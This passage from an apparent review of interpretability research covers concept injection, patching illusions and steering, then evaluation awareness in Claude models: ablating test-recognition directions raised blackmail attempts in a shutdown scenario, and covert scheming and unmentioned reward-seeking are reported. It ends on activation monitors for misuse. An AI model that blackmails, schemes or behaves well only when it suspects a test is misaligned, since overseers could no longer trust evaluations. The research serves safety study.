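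Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". That word was already prominent in the J-lens at the comma after "If so" in the experimenter's question. When the researchers added the J-lens direction for a different word during the user's turn, the model named that word in most trials. Injecting "lightning" made the word likely where the model had to name the thought, but not earlier in its reply.

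A general push would have raised "lightning" throughout the reply, so this is better evidence that the answer draws on a concept stored in the prompt. But it shows only what the model can do with a concept that researchers injected. "Elephant" is closer to normal operation because nobody injected it. Ablating "elephant" at that comma would test whether the model's ordinary guess depends on it.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested which part of an injected concept vector produces correct reports. As they had done with the probes for two-fact questions, they divided each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part had only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but injecting it produced correct reports nearly as often as injecting the J-lens direction itself. The remainder produced few correct reports, even when injected at several times the strength.

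The researchers also asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped its choice for another. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainders. As with the two-fact questions, the remainders acted through the J-space, since swapping them had no effect when the researchers held the relevant J-lens values at their normal levels.

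This division may help explain the low naming rates in Qwen and Llama. Lederman and Mahowald injected whole concept vectors. If most of such a vector lies outside the part a model can report, injecting it could disturb the network a great deal without enabling the model to name the concept. However, nobody has shown that the same proportions hold in Qwen and Llama.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether some injected concept vectors produce a "yes" in Gemma 3 27B simply because they point along a direction that makes the model agree. If so, reversing a vector that produces a "yes" should stop it from doing so. They took pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model readily detected, and injected both A − B and its reverse, B − A. In 23.3 per cent of these pairs, both vectors produced a "yes", which a single direction for agreement cannot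 explain.

They traced the answer to two groups of features. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model say "No". Naming the concept depends on mostly different mechanisms in later layers. Injecting "bread" can therefore change the answer from "No" to "Yes" without the model using the fact that the concept is bread.

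Models can detect an injected concept without reporting it. When Macar and colleagues ablated the direction associated with refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. On many trials where Qwen and Llama answered "no", the logit lens showed that the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal before later layers reversed it.

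### A direction made from two unused ones

An injection is usually a large disturbance, but a small, precise patch can be just as misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values and then into an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2·h2 + h3

The output always equals x, which the network passes along through h3. The value h1 also contains x, but the network doesn't use it. The value h2 could affect the output, but it is always zero.

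Suppose the input is x = 1, so h = (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches h along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, using values from a run with x = −1, where h = (−1, 0, −1). The inner product of h with v is 1/√2 in the original run and −1/√2 in the other, so the patch changes it by −√2. Adding −√2·v = (−1, −1, 0) to the original h gives (0, −1, 1). The output is then 2·(−1) + 1 = −1, the same as in the run with x = −1.

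| What the researcher replaces | New h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 together | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The part of h along v | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

The direction v combines h1, which varies but has no effect, with h2, which has an effect but normally doesn't vary. The patch adds half of any difference in h1 to h2.

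v would pass all the usual tests. Projecting h onto it gives x/√2, so a probe would be perfectly accurate. Ablating it turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 0 for every input, so v also looks necessary. Replacing h1 and h2 with values that occur together in a real run exposes the mistake, because the output doesn't change.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid, and that later heads copy the other one. The feed-forward block in layer 8 contributed little.

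The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They searched once inside that feed-forward block and once in the residual stream after it, then patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. In the table, a reduction of 100 per cent means the model no longer prefers "Mary" to "John" on average, and a higher figure means it prefers "John".

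| What they patched | Reduction in the preference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The block's whole hidden activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The disconnected part of the first direction is the part that the block's output weights cancel. Like h1, it cannot affect anything by itself, yet removing it eliminated most of the effect. For the residual-stream direction, the disconnected part is what the name-copying heads do not read, and removing it made little difference. The residual-stream direction is therefore a good candidate for one the model uses.

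In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, patching along a single direction could make the model give Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Patching the whole feed-forward activation had almost no effect on the model's preference between Paris and Rome.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" because they think the directions it describes reflect how networks distribute information. They also argue that flipping only 4.2 per cent of answers with a patch amounts to finding nothing, given that GPT-2 itself gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a patch that removes nearly half the preference matters even if it flips few answers.

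The reply also applies the check for a disconnected part to h3, the value that the small network really uses. Only a fifth of the effect remains, so the check would wrongly reject h3, but this result depends on how the researcher scales what is left after the removal. If the researcher scales it to length one, the patch changes h to (1, −0.8, 0.6) and the output to −1, which is the full effect. The same scaling also gives the full effect for v, because the network has only one output and therefore only one direction that can affect it. Unlike GPT-2's feed-forward block, which has 768 outputs, the small network is too simple for this check to separate a real route from a false one.

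Makelov and colleagues themselves raise a stronger objection, that a block could contain two signals that normally cancel and a patch along one direction could reveal one of them. They think this is possible but unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Since the search also succeeds with random weights, its success isn't good evidence of something the model learned.

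Successful interventions therefore need more cautious interpretation than some guides suggest. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says that causal attribution gives "definitive evidence" that a component drives the output. In the small network, the direction v would meet that standard.

### Directions that read well and directions that write well

A direction may detect a concept well but work poorly for changing the behaviour that seems to depend on it, as with some of the truth probes. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an extreme case with questions about real and invented entities. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question separated them perfectly. But steering along this direction made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. The direction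 apparently captured differences in how they had written the prompts.

Sparse autoencoder features have the same problem, because researchers usually name them after the texts that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the prompt, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. They use the logit lens to list the 20 words most associated with a feature's direction. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the listed words rises.

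One feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to "primary". Its input score is 0.82, and its output score is close to zero. Amplifying it moderately has no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly produces "school school school". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Amplifying it leads the model to write fluent text about, for example, a girl whose "hair was a mess".

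A low output score doesn't make "primary" a dashboard concept. The feature does affect the output, because the model writes "school" as a word that often follows "primary". The score only counts words associated with the feature itself, so it misses this effect. It would also miss the effect of "spider" in the question about legs, where the concept makes the model answer "8".

Arad and colleagues found mostly input features in the first half of the network and mostly output features in the last third. Selecting features by output score roughly doubled the number of related words in the steered text, while selecting random sets of the same size didn't help. This result is partly circular because both the score and the outcome count the same listed words.

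AxBench, a steering benchmark, provides a more independent test. Selection raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is relative to the lower scores AxBench had published for SAEs, so selection accounts for only some of it. Other work supports the general point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most correlated with a behaviour aren't the best for steering, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that another measure of a feature's effect on the output gives better results than the output score.

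The components with the largest causal effect may also represent something other than the concept in their label. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied relations such as "opposite of", which models can pick up from a few examples. They compared two ways to choose attention heads:

- For a function vector, they copied each head's typical activation into prompts with scrambled examples and kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer.
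- For a concept vector, they kept the heads whose activations were most alike whenever two prompts shared a relation, whether the prompts were in English, in French or in multiple-choice form.

In each case they added up the outputs of the chosen heads. The two methods chose almost entirely different heads, sharing between zero and four of their top 20 in each of the four models they tested.

They then gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt with two possible tasks, finding an opposite and translating into French. For "salty", the model normally preferred the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The table shows which words gained most when the researchers added each vector for "opposite of", in percentage points:

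| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice examples | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". The English examples alone suggest that the function vector represents the idea of an opposite. The other rows show that it also encodes the language and layout of the examples that produced it.

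This example covers only one word, and the figures come from the layer where each vector worked best. Across the experiments, concept vectors gave more consistent results when the format changed, but their effects were usually smaller, and they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations differ from those that drive performance on these tasks. Since concept vectors can still steer the model, they may contribute to the answer without being its main cause.

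### Three conditions for a strong effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a formula for how strongly a direction can promote a concept in a given context. They represent the concept by a set of words and ask how much a small step v in an activation raises their total probability:

change ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Here J is the Jacobian from this activation to the model's scores for the next token, so Jv is the change in those scores. The vector r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

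The first factor, capacity, is large if the step changes the relative scores of likely words. The second, responsiveness, is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when P is 50 per cent and about 0.1 when P is 1 per cent, so the effect at 1 per cent is about a fifth as large if the other two factors are unchanged. The third, alignment, is positive if the step favours the concept's words and negative if it favours others.

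A token can have high capacity but low alignment. In one example, the prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the researchers add a direction for "green". The last token has the most capacity, but its alignment is only 0.14. Alignment is 0.88 at the earlier word "green", and steering there has 3.2 times the effect on the answer.

Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. When alignment was low, steering along a concept's direction could suppress that concept. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied greatly between contexts. When Shafran and Geva applied a direction computed in one context to another, its alignment in early layers was less than a tenth of that of the best direction for the new context.

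These results make both successful and failed steering harder to interpret. Steering along a direction may fail because the concept's words are unlikely in that context, even if the model uses the concept elsewhere. It may also succeed only because the context already favours those words. The formula describes small changes and measures a concept only by the words that express it, so it doesn't show whether the model normally uses the direction.

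Shafran and Geva used capacity to build better probes by restricting them to directions that the later layers respond to. This improved a probe's typical steering score by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while its accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. An ordinary probe evidently relies in part on directions that help it detect a concept but have little effect on the output.

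### From a list of features to a false explanation

An invented example shows how these mistakes can combine. A model refuses to explain how to make a poison, and its most active SAE features are labelled "chemistry", "danger" and "apology". A researcher writes that the model recognises a chemistry question, associates it with danger and prepares an apology. The labels may all be accurate, but the researcher added the order and the causal links, which are not in the list of features.

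To check the explanation, the researcher adds "chemistry" to a question about baking bread, and the model refuses. But suppose the model works like this:

refusal score = harm + max(0, chemistry − 2)

It refuses when the score is above 0.5. In ordinary prompts, both concepts have values between 0 and 1, so the second term is zero.

| Question | Intervention | Harm | Chemistry | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
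| Making a poison | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| Making a poison | Ablate chemistry | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| Baking bread | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Baking bread | Add 1 to chemistry | 0 | 1 | 0 | Complies |
| Baking bread | Add 4 to chemistry | 0 | 4 | 2 | Refuses |

The steering result is real, but it depends on a value of the chemistry feature that no prompt produces. Someone who believed the false explanation might try to stop unnecessary refusals by weakening that feature, which would change nothing.

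An explanation can also be wrong when steering stays within the normal range. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which honesty and formality coincide. Suppose that adding a direction from those texts makes a model admit its mistakes more often. The researcher might credit honesty, although the direction represents formality and the model admits more mistakes when it writes formally. Prompts that call for casual honesty or formal deceit would separate honesty from formality.

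### Checking the claim

A sound test of the chemistry explanation would start with the values that chemistry takes in ordinary prompts. Copying values from real runs is safer than choosing a steering strength, but it isn't enough. The patch along v used a value from a real run and still produced a combination of h1 and h2 that never occurs. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through. They also compare a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole component.

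The test also needs random directions that disturb the network about as much as the concept's direction does. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tests directions in OLMo-2 7B for moral foundations, which are broad kinds of moral concern. Removing one foundation's direction hurt the model more on text about that foundation than on text about the others. This makes general damage a less likely explanation, but the paper acknowledges that its causal checks lack a random-direction control and don't rule out a generic effect of intervening.

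Checks for specificity have to resemble the original task. When Lederman and Mahowald asked steered models simple questions whose answer was plainly "no", the models showed little tendency to say "yes". The models made the false claims about hands and cows only when the researchers phrased the questions like the one about injected thoughts. A researcher who had used only the simple questions would have overestimated how much the models detect.

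Testing a direction on new prompts helps show whether it fits only the examples used to find it. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and places, and found that distributed alignment search can overfit when its training sentences contain few names. New names alone wouldn't have revealed the brackets and French words in the function vectors, so the prompts' layout and language have to vary too.

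The remaining check tests the route by which a concept affects the answer. If chemistry causes refusals by raising "danger", then holding "danger" at its original value while adding chemistry should stop the refusal. Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of check when they held the J-lens values fixed. It can only test a route that the researcher has thought of, so if the effect survives, the researcher learns that another route exists but not which one.

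A direction that reliably reduces invented answers is useful for controlling a model, whatever the direction represents. Makelov and colleagues take a similar view of fact editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about a fact. They don't count it as a fault if an edit works by activating a normally inactive pathway, since the purpose is to alter the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

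The explanation can still matter for how long an intervention keeps working. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, someone could set the output to any value by moving h along v. If further training reduced h1 to zero, patching along v from one input to another would no longer have any effect. The network's ordinary outputs wouldn't reveal this, because they don't depend on h1 and would still equal x for every input.

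## Awareness of being tested and behaviour in safety evaluations

Developers test a model's safety partly by putting it in invented situations where it could do harm. Such a test is informative only if the model would act the same way in a real situation. Many recent models represent that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some write this in their reasoning. If the concept "this is a test" drives the model's good behaviour, that behaviour may disappear when the model takes a situation to be real. If it is a dashboard concept, which only reflects the context, the test result is still valid, even when a readout shows the concept clearly.

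Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that give a model the chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Because Haiku often wrote that it recognised the test, Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations of that kind. Anthropic gave this reason in the model's system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

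Awareness of being tested makes a result too favourable only if the concept restrains the model in the test and is weaker or absent in comparable real situations. Suppose a model never blackmails anyone while "this is a test" is active and does so 7 per cent of the time otherwise. If the concept is active in every test, the measured rate is zero. The real rate is 7 per cent if the concept is never active in comparable real situations, but 3.5 per cent if it is active in half of them. Ablating the concept during a test provides evidence only about whether it restrains the model there.

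The second condition is uncertain because real events can also look staged. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes a passage from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card in which Anthropic says it expects refusals based on suspicion of a test to be rare in deployment. Anthropic adds that if a real situation seems outlandish, a model that voices doubt is safer than one that plays along.

### Blackmail with "fake" and "fictional" removed

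Gurnee and colleagues tested the first condition in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day.

The J-lens shows "leverage", "scandal" and "black" (the first part of "blackmail") at the emails about the affair. It shows "threat", "survival" and "preservation" at the announcement of the shutdown, and "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before the model's reply. It also shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

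To test whether this suspicion affects the reply, the researchers reviewed the tokens that appeared in the lens's top 20 anywhere in six versions of the prompt. They chose 28 that they considered clear signs of recognising an artificial scenario, including "simulation", "benchmark", "mock" and the fragment "evalu". They then ablated these tokens' directions at every position, in the layers where the lens gives coherent readouts, and sampled 30 responses to each prompt.

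| | Unaltered model | With 28 directions ablated |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had no effect and the responses were independent, all 13 blackmail attempts would fall in the ablated half about one time in 10,000. Responses to the same prompt aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The unaltered model's true rate may not be zero, since a model that attempted blackmail 1 per cent of the time would produce no attempts in 180 responses about one time in six.

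After the ablation, the model still declined in most responses, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is only one of the causes of the good behaviour.

The 28 directions also cover more than awareness of tests. "Fake" and "sham" could represent a suspicion that the emails are fraudulent. In another of the paper's transcripts, "fake" was prominent while Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results, which it apparently thought had been planted to manipulate it. A model that stops suspecting fraud may act differently even if it never considered whether it was being tested.

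### The concept or the written words

An outside researcher who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request raised a simpler explanation. Ablating the J-lens direction for a word makes the model less likely to write that word. Sonnet 4.5 writes out its reasoning before it acts, and everything it writes becomes input for what follows. Once it has written that the scenario is "clearly a test of my ethics", the rest of its reasoning tends to build on that sentence. The ablation may change the decision only by preventing the model from writing that sentence.

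On this account, the written sentence restrains the model, and whatever the model represented while reading the emails may have no effect on its behaviour. If only written recognition affects behaviour, a developer running safety tests can find the affected responses by reading the model's reasoning, but if unspoken recognition affects it too, a response that never mentions a test may still be misleading about how the model behaves outside tests.

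The unaltered runs provide some evidence against the simpler explanation. In 52 of them (about 29 per cent), the model did not state that the scenario was a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of the 52. With the ablation, the rate of blackmail attempts among responses without such a statement was about 13 in 175. At that rate, 52 responses should contain about four attempts, and there would be none about one time in fifty. For this reason, the reviewer also thinks some real effect is likely. But the unaltered model may have omitted the statement mostly on whichever of the six prompts were least likely to lead to blackmail, so the two groups may not be comparable.

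Three further experiments would separate the accounts better:

| Experiment | Result if only the written words matter | Result if the unspoken concept matters |
|---|---|---|
| Block the 28 tokens in the output and leave the activations alone | Blackmail rises | Blackmail stays near zero |
| Ablate the directions only while the model reads the prompt | Blackmail stays near zero, provided the model still writes that it is a test | Blackmail rises |
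| Give both versions the same written reasoning, with no mention of a test, and compare the next decision | No difference | More blackmail with the ablation |

None of these controls is perfect, but together they would be informative. A model that can't write "fake" may write "this looks like a setup" instead, and one that reads the prompt under ablation may represent the scenario as fake again as it writes. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar separation in their work on injected thoughts, where they injected a concept only during the user's turn. Their account of the blackmail experiment compares full ablation with no ablation and reports none of these controls, nor one that ablates 28 unrelated directions.

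The same paper describes an SAE feature that responds to hoaxes and April Fools' papers. Its J-lens readout is "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The passages that activate it include scientific prose, for example about neutron capture or the Hubble constant, so a researcher who looked only at those passages might label it "technical exposition". The feature is also active on the blackmail prompt, and suppressing it reduced the number of responses that called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. The feature therefore helps drive what the model says about the scenario, but this result doesn't show whether it affects the decision to blackmail.

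*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studies training that aims to reduce scheming. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, describes scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The researchers edited models' written reasoning directly, removing or adding statements of awareness of being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning expressed this awareness and more common when it didn't.

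That makes written awareness of a test an engine for the models' actions, as the simpler explanation of the blackmail result requires. It doesn't show whether a model that recognises a test without writing about it would also change its behaviour.

### Turning an activation into text and back

To study awareness that a model doesn't write down, researchers need a readout that can express more than single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used in its audits of new models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone.

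Both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that the activations come from. They first learn from summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After that, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations from which the reconstructor can get close to the original, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. The measure of success is:

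explained share = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the share of variance explained is 0.7. This share is 0.3 to 0.4 with the summaries alone and 0.6 to 0.8 with the finished NLAs.

The explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from explanations made the reconstructions worse than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

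Some of the explanations' style also comes from the training. Opus 4.5 wrote the first summaries under instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. An explanation that reads like a train of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model was thinking that way.

### Unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine tests of ability. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript of the model's responses, and a second model judged whether the explanation for each token expressed awareness of being evaluated. If any did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. In one blackmail transcript, the model's written reasoning never suggested that the scenario was a test, but an explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario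 designed to manipulate me".

By this measure, awareness appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output never included a statement that it was in a test. Such statements appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

The 5 per cent threshold is based on transcripts of real use. The researchers flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate for this kind of use could plausibly be between 0.5 and 14 per cent. Small errors also add up, because one flagged token is enough to flag a transcript. If the procedure wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. A rate just above the threshold is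 therefore weak evidence that a model was aware of being tested.

The method also misses some awareness of being tested, and on the blackmail evaluation it found less than the model stated openly. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss a short statement, but even the explanations for tokens right beside such statements didn't mention a test. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, because a reading of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

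Used that way, the measure gives sensible results. The researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, for example by turning an exam question about a compound into a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

A much simpler readout gives similar results. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly the J-lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" relative to a hundred unrelated words. After the same rewriting, the score fell on all eleven evaluations, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. They also compared the score with the NLA at the start of the model's turns in other transcripts. A position that the NLA had flagged scored higher than one it hadn't about 85 per cent of the time.

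This agreement is evidence that the activations carry information about whether a situation is a test, but not that Opus 4.6 acts on it.

### Reconstruction and causation

Training rewards an NLA for describing whatever accounts for most of the variation in an activation, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers. The first encodes the genre of the text, with a variance of 9, and has no effect on what the model does. The second encodes whether the situation is a test, with a variance of 1, and determines what the model does.

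| What the explanation conveys | Average squared error | Explained share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the genre | 1 | 0.9 |
| Only whether it is a test | 9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

An explanation can therefore score 0.9 even if it omits the engine concept. If the variances were reversed and the model acted on the genre, training would favour the explanation that mentions the test, even though the test would have no effect on behaviour.

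The reconstructor converts explanations into activations, so a researcher can edit an explanation and steer the model with the difference between the activations for the original and edited versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. When the system prompt contained a reward function that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. Without the reward function, it always gave an odd number.

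Researchers took explanations for the last character of the reward function's closing tag and changed "reward" to "penalty", so that even numbers appeared to lose points. Steering with the difference at that one token made odd answers more common and was more effective than a random vector, while every answer was still a number.

This result avoids the main objection to the blackmail experiment. The reply contained no reasoning about rewards through which the effect could have worked, and making the model more likely to write "penalty" wouldn't make it choose an odd number. The result is therefore good evidence that an unspoken concept of how someone will score an answer can drive that answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The concept that even numbers earn a reward also differs from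 the concept of being in a safety test.

A failed edit would have been harder to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers changed a planned rhyme in an explanation from "rabbit" to "mouse". Adding the difference between the edited and original reconstructions to the activation changed Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time, but replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction never did. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, replacement worked consistently with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The failure on Opus 4.6 may therefore be due to the choice of layer or an imperfect reconstruction.

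### Suppressing awareness in audits of Claude models

Anthropic has also steered against evaluation awareness in audits before releasing new models, starting with the audit described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the steering directions came from SAE features and from pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as real or as fiction. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. Steering against such features made the model much less likely to say it was being tested and, in some cases, made misaligned behaviour more common.

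That is evidence that awareness restrained the model in some of the tests, but it doesn't show that awareness accounts for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in tests where it couldn't have known it was being tested, because it had little context and could easily have met an identical situation in real use. This evidence is only observational, but it doesn't depend on how well the steering worked.

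Counting how often a model mentions tests is a poor substitute for such experiments, because a model can mention tests less often without being worse at recognising them. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the model mentioned tests less than half as often as Sonnet 4.5 had (17.1 against 36.3 per cent with written reasoning, and 12.7 against 26.5 per cent without it). Yet Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.5 system card that when the institute asked the models directly whether a scenario was a test, Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 per cent more accurate than Sonnet 4.5.

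For Opus 4.6, the effects on behaviour were smaller and more specific. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested led to modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). Other evaluations showed limited effects.

Those limited effects don't establish that awareness had no influence on behaviour. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from the audit, six showed almost no awareness, spoken or unspoken, even without steering, so there was little to suppress. On the other three, both kinds of awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. However, thezvi describes Anthropic as finding that the steering affected unspoken awareness much less than spoken awareness, at least by some measures. If unspoken awareness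 remained despite the steering, unchanged behaviour is weak evidence of whether the model uses it.

The interventions on Claude models support different conclusions:

| Intervention | Change in behaviour | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating 28 J-lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 | Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 | Whether the unspoken concept or the written words mattered |
| Steering against awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | Misalignment rose in some cases | How much of the model's improvement awareness explains |
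| Steering against awareness in Opus 4.6 | Modest rise in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, little change elsewhere | Whether the steering removed unspoken awareness, and whether there was any to remove |
| Changing "reward" to "penalty" in Opus 4.6 | More odd numbers than with a random vector | Whether the result extends beyond one fragile prompt |

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use. But Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

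The concept of being tested seems to be an engine in Opus 4.6's responses to misuse evaluations, and Anthropic sees two possible consequences. The model may help with harmful requests more often in real use than in tests, because real requests don't activate the concept. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests and the test results would hold for real use.

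thezvi suggests that this shouldn't be hard to investigate. A researcher could take harmful requests that real users had sent, check whether the concept is active when the model reads them, and suppress it there. If the model then complied more often than it did after steering with random directions of the same size, the concept would be protecting it in real use as well. If the concept was rarely active on those requests to begin with, the original tests probably made the model look safer than it is.

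## False alarms in monitors for deception and misuse

Safety tests cover only the situations their designers thought of, so developers also monitor models while people use them. A second language model can read every conversation, but this may double the cost if it is as capable as the model it checks. An activation monitor is much cheaper because it applies a probe to activations the model already computes. If the probe's reading is high enough, the developer can block the reply, send the conversation for a closer check or alert a person.

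A model's activations reflect whatever text it is processing. A chemistry lesson, a story about a con man or a news report that quotes a threat can therefore raise a monitor's score when nobody in the conversation is making a weapon, lying or threatening anyone.

### From activations to an alarm

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini. Such a monitor works in three steps:

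1. The probe gives each token's activation a score.
2. A pooling rule combines the scores into one number for the whole text.
3. The monitor raises an alarm if that number is above a threshold.

The pooling rule matters most in long texts. Suppose two conversations have 1,000 tokens each, and the threshold is 0. One contains an attack, where ten neighbouring tokens score 5 each. The other is harmless, but one ambiguous word scores 3. All other tokens in both conversations score −1.

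| Pooling rule | Attack | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.94 | −0.996 |
| Highest single token | 5 | 3 |
| Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens | 5 | −0.6 |

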